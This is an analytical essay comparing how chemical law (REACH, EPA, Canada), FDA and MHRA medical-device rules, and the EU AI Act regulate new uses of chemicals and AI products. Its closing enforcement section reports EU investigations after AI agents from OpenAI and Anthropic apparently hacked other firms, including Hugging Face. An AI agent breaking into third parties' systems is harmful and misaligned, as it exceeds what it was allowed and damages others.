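The court had already considered a similar problem. Sweden had challenged an authorisation for lead chromate pigments, and a lower EU court annulled it in 2019. The Commission's appeal, decided in February 2021, was the first time the higher court had examined how to assess safer alternatives under REACH, according to *Media reaction* (2021) by the environmental law group ClientEarth. The group argued in *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation* that the chromium trioxide decision reflected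 a lenient policy rather than a one-off mistake. The Commission's later review of its other pending applications gave this argument some support. It found that 12 did not comply, mostly because applicants had not properly justified the function and performance they needed.

The Commission now advises applicants to group products by function and required performance. Applicants don't have to assess every product separately, but an inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to. The Commission warns against phrases such as "various items" and "for demanding sectors". Any law that requires firms to name their uses would need a similar test, even if the law let an AI developer file for all its customers.

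### What the annulment changed for the firms using it

Companies could keep using chromium trioxide after the annulment. The court kept the authorisation in effect for a year because removing it immediately would have left the uses unregulated. The Commission did not make a new decision in that time. From 20 April 2024, the suppliers were therefore in the same legal position as if they had applied on time and were still waiting for an answer. REACH allows use to continue in that situation, but the conditions and monitoring duties in the annulled authorisation no longer applied.

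In May 2025, more than two years after Parliament won its case, the Commission had still not replaced the decision. Downstream firms had fewer legal duties under the authorisation system than before the judgment, although other laws on worker safety and pollution still applied. The Commission noted that in an earlier case, a firm that lost its authorisation had voluntarily kept at least some of the conditions. This may have protected some workers, but a regulator can't rely on firms to do so.

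The firms also faced considerable uncertainty. If the Commission refused the suppliers' application, a customer would have to stop using chromium trioxide until it had its own authorisation. Applying separately wouldn't remove that risk, because the deadline to apply and keep using the chemical during the review had passed in 2016. Firms that treated tin-plated steel had been in a better position, since individual companies had obtained their own authorisations before the shared one expired.

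### From authorisation towards a restriction

Narrower applications are easier to assess, but there are more of them. The Commission said in 2025 that the number of applications was well beyond its capacity and was causing considerable delays. It encouraged firms with the same use and similar safety measures to apply together, so long as this didn't make the description of the use too broad again.

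The Commission had already asked ECHA in September 2023 to prepare a restriction as an alternative. A restriction is a general rule that applies to everyone without individual applications. ECHA's proposal, published in April 2025, would ban chromium trioxide and related chromium compounds except in listed categories of use, where firms would have to keep worker exposure and emissions below set limits. Such a proposal becomes law only after ECHA's committees have given opinions and the Commission and member states have agreed.

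A restriction would still regulate by use, but a plating company would check its measurements against a published limit instead of proving that it had no alternative. This would simplify enforcement and save the Commission from reviewing hundreds of applications. It would also put less pressure on firms to look for substitutes, and ECHA would have to demonstrate the risk and justify the limits itself.

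### Comparing the three systems

The EU needs two columns because its duty to report an uncovered use is so different from authorisation.

| | United States: new-use notice | Canada: new-activity notice | EU: report of an uncovered use | EU: authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The firm that plans to make, import or process the chemical for the use, and sometimes its supplier | Anyone planning to use, make or import the substance for the activity, or a supplier on behalf of its clients | The customer | A supplier, a user, or several firms together |
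| What triggers filing | A use that EPA has listed for that chemical | An activity that the government has listed for that substance, often above a set quantity | A use outside the conditions that the supplier has covered | Any non-exempt use of a listed substance after a set date |
| Does silence permit the use? | No | Yes, once the assessment period ends | Yes, because no approval is needed | No, but a firm covered by a timely application can continue while it waits |
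| Who bears the burden of proof | Shared: EPA must make a finding, but a lack of information is enough for it to impose limits | Mostly the government, which must suspect toxicity before it can act, though the firm supplies the data | The firm, which assesses its own use | The applicant |

The effect of a delay in review depends on the system. In the United States, the firm has to wait. In Canada, ministers who miss the deadline can no longer stop a new activity before it starts. Under EU authorisation, a firm that applied in time can carry on until the Commission decides, so a slow review benefits the applicant even though the applicant formally bears the burden of proof.

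## Medical software built on general-purpose models

Chemical laws define a use by what people do with a substance, such as spraying it, whereas medical device law starts with what the maker claims its product is for. Two apps built on the same general-purpose model could therefore give a patient the same answer about the same pill, even though device law covered only one of them.

### Why the maker's claims matter

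The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition to exclude software for running a hospital, keeping patient records, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress also excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, so long as they can check the basis for a recommendation themselves.

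FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices so far are in the middle class, and their makers have usually reached the market by filing a "premarket notification", or 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which includes having the same intended use. Like a significant new use notice for a chemical, the filing works as an application, because the maker can't sell the device until FDA clears it.

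In December 2025, for example, FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan their doctor sets. In the clearance letter, FDA (2025) said the company must file again before making a major change to the app's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. UpDoc's instructions exclude patients with type 1 diabetes. To offer them the app, the company would probably need a new clearance, even if it barely changed the code.

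UpDoc's maker can change the app in some ways without filing again, because FDA also cleared a "predetermined change control plan", which lists future modifications and how the company will test them. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes six categories of modification, including new languages, new insulin products and new ways to enter data. None of them may alter the app's core clinical decisions.

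The UK also relies on the maker's claims. A manufacturer sets out a product's "intended purpose" in its labelling, instructions and promotional material, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). That purpose determines whether the product is a medical device and, if so, its risk class. The EU AI Act uses the same concept for AI systems in general.

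This gives makers a fairly clear trigger for filing, because a company usually knows what it has written on its own label, whereas Inhance didn't know it was making a listed chemical. However, people can start using a product in a new way without the maker changing the label.

### Off-label use and the role of clinicians

Off-label use means using a product for a purpose its maker did not claim and the regulator did not review. Under the US federal device statute, FDA generally may not interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device off-label to treat a patient. The maker may not promote that use without clearance, but the practitioner doesn't have to notify anyone.

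There are good reasons for this freedom. A doctor may know of evidence for a use that the maker has no commercial reason to submit to FDA, and a patient with a rare disease may have no better option. The doctor can also lose their licence or be sued for malpractice. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that when an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices, some members questioned whether the agency should get involved in accountability for them, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

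But this arrangement gives FDA no record of new uses. When a hospital starts using a device for a new purpose, the agency may not find out unless something goes wrong, whereas a firm that starts a listed use of a chemical has to notify its regulator.

With general-purpose models, off-label use is easier and supervising it is harder. A conventional insulin calculator can't read an X-ray, but an app built on a general-purpose model may try to answer almost any medical question unless its maker blocks it. If a patient at home asks a wellness app about chest pain, no clinician is there to exercise the judgement that justifies leaving off-label use alone.

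### Two British products near the boundary

On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop about products whose purpose might expand in this way. Participants came from companies, clinical practice, regulators, universities and patient groups. The MHRA report records their views and is not agency policy.

One of the products was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation, transcribes it, picks out the clinically relevant details and drafts notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. If TORTUS started to support diagnosis or clinical decisions, it would probably move to a higher class, but its function could change gradually. Suppose a patient mentions a sore knee and then chest pain. TORTUS could record them in that order, put the chest pain first, or add a list of possible causes. The list looks like decision support, but the reordering is harder to classify.

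The other product was Nu, an AI health coach from the digital healthcare company Numan. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, so it is not a medical device. The company planned to have it explain customers' blood test results. Participants thought Nu might come close to being a medical device when it began to interpret a person's medical data to diagnose, treat or manage a condition, or when Numan claimed it could.

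They also looked for more general signs that a product had acquired a medical purpose, such as verbs like "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe" in the maker's description, or outputs that predicted disease risk or suggested a change of dose. But they warned against relying on single words. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but participants felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They were also unsure whether an app makes a diagnosis when it tells a user she has low iron, or only when it tells her she is anaemic.

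Participants distinguished "You may have this disease", which they thought left the decision to the user, from "You have this disease", which they thought probably made the product a medical device. This distinction seems too easy to evade, because a company could add "may" to every answer without making a frightened user any less likely to act on it. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with the UK's existing approach to classifying devices, under which even an indicative diagnosis can count as direct diagnosis if the product is for lay users.

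Participants argued more convincingly that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, and that regulators should look at what the product does and the risk it creates. A maker's intentions don't reliably predict a language model's output unless the maker has built in technical limits. Participants suggested restricting answers to defined uses, disabling diagnostic answers in non-clinical tools, and directing users who describe something dangerous to a professional.

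Such limits can drive users away. If Nu refuses to explain a blood test, the customer can paste the result into a general chatbot, whose developer claims no medical purpose and may not have set such limits. Participants strongly recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. Requiring this would remove the unfair competition, but a regulator would first have to define medical advice, which participants found difficult even for one wellness coach. The requirement would also deprive people of useful answers, and regulators couldn't reliably enforce it against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

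Someone also has to notice when a product is being used outside its intended purpose. Participants wanted manufacturers to monitor performance data and outside signals such as customer reviews, because a lay user may not know what uses the maker has validated. They said clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors". They also proposed a way to report such use, and a light form of oversight that would make all products used in healthcare visible, including those that aren't devices. Makers of products that fall just outside the definition of a device could publish "disqualification statements" explaining why, but the MHRA couldn't enforce these because it would have no authority over the products.

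Clinicians can also be poor at catching problems, and the more accurate TORTUS proves, the less carefully they may check its notes. That would remove a safeguard without any change to the software or its label. EPA can designate the omission of a precaution as a significant new use of a chemical, but a device regime based on the maker's claims has no obvious equivalent for a clinic that stops reading the notes.

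### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Before its first advisory committee meeting on generative AI, FDA published *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which notes that developers don't generally intend general-purpose models to be medical devices, and that other companies usually adapt them for medical products. One company might use a model to identify tumour tissue on a biopsy image, while another uses the same model in a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. If a product's intended use is unclear, FDA may find it hard to decide which risk class and requirements apply.

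On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The page also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision or entirely alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain requires a trip to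 the emergency department is high-risk. Software that acts alone is less risky when it prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection than when it starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA treats informing and directing as ends of a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even without the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. This is a better test than the British participants' distinction between "may have" and "have". It also covers conversations that become more directive over time, where a reviewer who looked only at the first answer would miss dangerous advice given later. For example, a patient who asks whether a new pill causes headaches might first get a list of side effects and,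 six messages later, an instruction to skip tonight's dose.

Software for patients may also carry more risk than software for professionals, since patients are less able to judge an answer. The FDA counts it as an error when a tool sends too few people to hospital, which delays treatment, and when it sends too many, which causes anxiety and unnecessary care.

### Testing the finished device

FDA would test the final device as patients or clinicians will use it, with its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model. FDA approval, which some people want to copy for all powerful AI models, would therefore still apply to particular medical products. Two firms that built on the same model would each have to show that their own device was safe and effective.

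The range of possible questions and answers is too large to test completely, so the FDA is considering assessing these devices much as doctors are assessed, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A company would first run standard tests of areas such as medical knowledge, recognition of emergencies, and whether the device stays within its purpose when a user tries to push it further. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, for example by running the device on past patient records, letting it work alongside clinicians who don't see its answers, or having actors play patients. Independent clinicians could also judge its performance on real cases, and the riskiest devices might need a clinical study that follows new patients.

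Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on an FDA law blog, argues that these are mostly new names for familiar kinds of testing. She also notes that the paper doesn't explain how to specify what a device should do when its software's outputs vary, which a company has to do before it can set a passing score. This is the intended-use problem again, because a test can't establish that a device stays within its purpose if nobody has defined that purpose precisely.

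### Master files from model developers

A company that builds a medical device on another developer's model may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model. FDA suggests that the developer could voluntarily submit a confidential "foundation model device master file". The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, the device maker could refer FDA to the file without seeing it.

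FDA already keeps master files for other products. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to the arrangement for a drug sold in gel capsules, where the capsule maker can tell FDA about the ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

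This would move information along the supply chain without exposing trade secrets, and FDA could read about a popular model once instead of piecing its properties together from dozens of applications. But a developer with many other customers may see little reason to prepare a file for a few medical firms. Innolitics reports that the paper mentions the "limited incentive to disclose" and includes a question about what would make the files useful. One possible incentive is that device makers might prefer a model that comes with a file.

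Even a good file can go out of date, because a device can start behaving differently when the developer updates the model, without its maker having done anything. FDA asks how makers should detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Makers could repeat the original tests after every change and compare the results. A change control plan like UpDoc's may help with updates the maker can describe in advance, but the maker will often not know what the developer plans to change.

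### Monitoring in exchange for earlier uncertainty

FDA's most consequential question is whether it could accept more uncertainty when clearing a device if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the tests periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring after release can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a financial interest in cheaper applications, but the argument is reasonable for software whose behaviour can change after every update.

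EPA relied for years on what the company sent in about GenX, which suggests caution here. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects FDA to also rely heavily on companies for updates about their devices. Lenz adds that FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that it may need new powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. If FDA accepted weaker evidence before release, it would need to be able to check the monitoring data and act on it quickly.

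Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also doesn't explain when generative AI software becomes a device, what evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### Whether FDA has authorised a generative AI device

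The FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. That appears to conflict with a claim by the maker of the UpDoc app, which describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

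The app's design is the likely explanation. Patients can talk to UpDoc by voice or text, and a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose from the doctor's plan. FDA's decision summary refers to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. In 2024 FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the device's output or functionality. FDA may have concluded that UpDoc's language model was not integral, though it has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

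UpDoc shows how a company can fit a general-purpose model into device law. The model can't invent a dose, so FDA could compare the app with an older insulin calculator. This approach doesn't help much with a product whose main function is answering open-ended medical questions.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" designation to several generative AI tools, most recently Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation does not permit a company to sell its product. A separate pilot programme, TEMPO, lets participating companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI agent.

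### The case against treating these products as devices

FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance. They argued that the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. This argument is persuasive when the software has a hidden fault, but less so when a doctor chooses to use the tool for something the maker never claimed it could do. The groups also have an interest in limiting their members' liability.

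Other critics doubt that the device framework fits at all. *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024), an opinion article in Harvard Business Review, objects that FDA generally requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for very specific clinical purposes, while generative AI can serve many. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people would instead regulate these systems as a form of intelligence closer to a health care provider. The American College of Radiology is more moderate and says that FDA needs to update its pathways for the new technology, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

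AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, replied in the same debate that FDA already has sufficient powers before and after release. Existing law has some flexibility, such as change control plans and exemptions from premarket notification for some moderate-risk devices. Lenz also thinks the paper's ideas for testing before release would fit within existing processes. FDA can therefore borrow from how doctors are examined without licensing software as if it were a doctor. Under a licence, a developer could also replace the model overnight and keep the same name, a problem that doesn't arise with doctors.

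FDA can't review every possible medical use of a general-purpose model, as critics say, but a company that wants to sell a medical product can usually choose a narrower purpose and build limits around it, as UpDoc did. The more serious weakness is that device law encourages companies to avoid medical claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. General chatbots are also mostly outside FDA's oversight, even though nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey said they had used them for mental health.

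Device law therefore gives little protection to a patient who asks a general chatbot about a pill, however well FDA reviews products marketed as medical. FDA could look beyond a product's formal claims to its realistic outputs, which is roughly what the British participants wanted. But if giving any medical answer made a product a device, nearly every general chatbot would become one, and FDA has not yet said where it would draw the line.

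## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act classified systems by intended purpose, as medical device law does. A tool sold for scoring job applicants would count as high-risk, but one sold for sorting holiday photographs would not.

General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme. A developer that offers a model for almost any task hasn't named a purpose that a regulator can look up in a list. The firm that later picks a purpose usually lacks the training records and test results that the law requires it to document. The member states and the European Parliament were still negotiating the law when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They added a chapter on general-purpose models before the law was published in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates.

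The final act therefore regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capability. It uses the word "provider" for both. The provider of a model is its developer, while the provider of a system is whoever makes it, or has it made, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model is both kinds of provider.

### High-risk uses and what they require

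Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. The second is if its use falls under one of the eight headings in Annex III, which include education, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services such as credit.

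Ranking job applicants is clearly on Annex III's list of high-risk uses, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Annex III doesn't list drafting emails or giving general health advice, so a chatbot that answers a patient's question about a pill would normally be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed an independent assessment. The patient has no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons.

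Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the training and test data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider must then show that the system meets these requirements. For every heading in Annex III except biometrics, the provider checks compliance itself and doesn't need an official's approval.

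An employer that uses a ranking tool is a deployer and has lighter duties than the tool's provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them, which they often don't learn now.

Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers must also assess how a system listed in Annex III could affect people's fundamental rights before they deploy it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they will have to send the results to the national authority and update the assessment if relevant elements change. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to give notice of a new use. The duty would cover a city council that uses such a system to rank applicants for a job in its parks department, but not a private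 garden centre that does the same.

### The self-assessed exemption and the EU database

Some systems fall under a heading in Annex III but have little influence on anyone's life. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
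- it looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the matter properly;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement alone. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the authorities if they ask.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating their performance at work using their personal data. A tool that converts CVs to a standard layout could therefore qualify, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly could not. Tools that summarise applications are harder to classify. A summary that picks out each applicant's strengths and weaknesses is already an evaluation, even if the vendor calls it preparatory work.

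Providers must register themselves and most Annex III systems in an EU database before the systems go on the market or into service. They must also register systems they consider exempt. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this second duty, which would have left the authorities without a list of providers that had treated their systems as exempt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duty and simplified the registration form.

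Most of the database is public, and each entry describes the system's intended purpose. This could give the EU a better record of existing uses than EPA had when it wrote the rule it later applied to Inhance. But only public authorities and those acting for them must register their own use of a system, so a single entry for a ranking tool may cover thousands of private employers.

### How the Commission can add uses to the list

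The Commission must review Annex III every year. It may add a use without new legislation if the use falls under one of the eight existing headings and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. Parliament or the member states can block the addition. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

An addition to Annex III covers every system intended for the added use, whereas EPA has to list new uses chemical by chemical. However, the Commission can't add a ninth heading by itself. If chatbots that give general health advice caused serious harm, legislators would probably have to amend the Act to classify them as high-risk under Annex III.

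### Duties for the model itself

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whatever people use the model for. Under Article 53, a developer must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

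Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack.

A developer must notify the Commission when a model's training compute reaches 10^25 operations, but this doesn't delay the model's release. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and its criteria include how many people and businesses use the model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once the developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there. These user counts don't measure what people do with the model.

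The notice therefore covers a new product, and a new use of the same model doesn't require another notice. The closest thing to a notice of new uses is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the model rules. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk. It also promises to update the report if changes in how people use the model, or build it into other systems, seriously undermine its earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable. It can make these updates only if it knows about the changes.

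### When changing a model creates a new model provider

A firm that adapts a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification is significant, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a page introducing its 2025 guidance. The threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the firm can't find or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

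Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a recruitment firm fine-tunes it on old job applications with 10^21 operations. The firm would have to use 10,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Even a modifier that crossed the threshold and became the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model would have to document only its changes.

This test spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they barely altered. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards. It also doesn't depend on how the model is used. The recruitment firm would not become a model provider, but it would be the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the result for ranking applicants.

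### Article 25 and a change of purpose

Article 25 is the closest the Act comes to a rule on new uses. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets out three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract may allocate the duties differently;
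- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The 2021 proposal covered a change of purpose only if the system was already high-risk, so it would not have covered a firm that turned an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment tool. The final Act covers that firm even if the firm does not change the software.

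The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specified that this means supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

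Like a significant new use rule, Article 25 applies when someone starts a listed use. But EPA's rule bars the firm from starting until the agency has decided, while Article 25 makes the firm responsible for checking its own compliance. In this respect, Article 25 is closer to the REACH rule for uses that a supplier hasn't covered.

### Example: an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot

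Suppose an employer subscribes to a general chatbot and starts using it to rank job applicants in January 2028, when the Annex III rules will be in force. Whether the employer becomes a provider depends largely on what the developer has written about the chatbot.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment in May. The guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking job applicants plainly is. A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses would not be enough if the provider's advertising showed a recruiter using the system to sort CVs. The guidelines would not bind the courts.

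| Situation | Provider of the high-risk system | What the developer owes under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer offers the chatbot for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. | The developer. The employer is only a deployer. | No help to a new provider, because there isn't one. The developer must meet the high-risk requirements itself. |
| The developer consistently presents the chatbot for other tasks, such as customer service, but doesn't rule out turning it into a high-risk system. | The employer | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing |
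| The developer clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses. | The employer | No duty to help as the original provider |
| A software firm builds a ranking tool on the developer's model and sells it to the employer. | The software firm | Information, access and other help, as set out in a written agreement |

A developer of a general chatbot has a strong reason to rule out high-risk uses. Doing so consistently keeps the chatbot outside the high-risk rules and frees the developer from the duty to help anyone who ignores the exclusion. That duty will therefore matter mostly for systems with a narrower purpose.

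An employer that ignores the exclusion takes on duties it probably can't meet. It would have to write technical documentation for a system whose training it knows almost nothing about, test it for accuracy and bias, and set up a quality management system. It could ask the developer for a written agreement under Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of AI systems and models and has no exception for excluded uses. But a developer that forbids ranking applicants is unlikely to sign an agreement that helps a customer do it. The employer's realistic choices are to stop or buy a product made for recruitment.

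The exclusion thus works almost like a ban for employers who understand the law. This has some merit, because an employer that can't test a ranking tool shouldn't rely on it to choose staff. However, Article 25 doesn't require a developer to act when it sees a customer ranking applicants in breach of its terms, whereas a US chemical supplier must act when it learns that a customer has begun a listed use without notice.

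It is also unclear how much an employer must do to "modify the intended purpose" of a chatbot. An employer that gives the chatbot a standing instruction to score every application would probably have done so. A recruiter who pastes in twelve applications one afternoon may only be misusing the product, since the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has written, and the recruiter has not changed that text. But Article 25 names deployers among those who can become providers, which suggests that using a system differently can be enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and they need to settle this point.

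An authority may not know beforehand that an employer will use a chatbot to rank job applicants. If the employer has become a provider, it must register the system before putting it into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so this duty applies even if the employer sells nothing. But registration doesn't start a review, and an employer that doesn't know about Article 25 won't register. If the developer is the provider, the developer registers the chatbot, and a private employer can start ranking applicants without telling any authority.

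If a software firm sells the tool, the firm registers it and the employer again has nothing to file. The developer is supposed to give the firm the information it needs under a written agreement. Suppliers of most open-source components need not make such agreements, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models must. It is hard to see how a developer that has published its weights can do this when it does not know most of the firms using them.

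### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The most important change was to delay the rules for Annex III uses, including Article 25, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help firms comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

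| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including those on social scoring and on inferring emotions at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the model duties, and most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale before August |
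| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, an employer can use a chatbot to rank applicants without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection and discrimination laws still apply. The model's developer already has duties under the Act.

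The ninth ban covers systems that their makers intend for producing this material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. A developer therefore cannot rely on its terms of service alone and has to build in protections that work. This would be a better test for general chatbots than Article 25's current one, which lets a developer avoid responsibility by ruling out a use in writing.

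The Omnibus also clarified how the Act treats systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model by then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exception for existing models resembles the protection for ongoing uses of chemicals, but it is wider because it also covers sales to new customers. It also gives vendors more than a year to get a ranking tool onto the market before the rules apply. EPA's early cut-off date is meant to prevent this kind of rush. Because software changes often, how long the exception lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

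The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. In the hiring example, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot's developer and a national authority would supervise the employer. Each would see only part of the arrangement unless they shared information, which two EPA offices failed to do over GenX.

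Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time without fixing excessive demands on high-risk systems. This criticism is fair for the employer. If it couldn't document a chatbot's training in 2026, it won't find that any easier in December 2027. But the extra time does help firms that were waiting for standards, and the longer list of what an original provider owes its successor is a real improvement for successors that receive the help.

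### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests followed a series of security incidents at large AI companies.

By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.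 Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal proceedings could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

These cases concern the duties for general-purpose models, because the rules for high-risk uses don't apply yet. They also show the limits of requiring notification based on training compute. The Commission can learn from such a filing that a powerful model exists, but not that an agent built on it has broken into another company's computers. To learn about a break-in, it depends on incident reports, which arrive after the harm, and on developers' answers to its questions.

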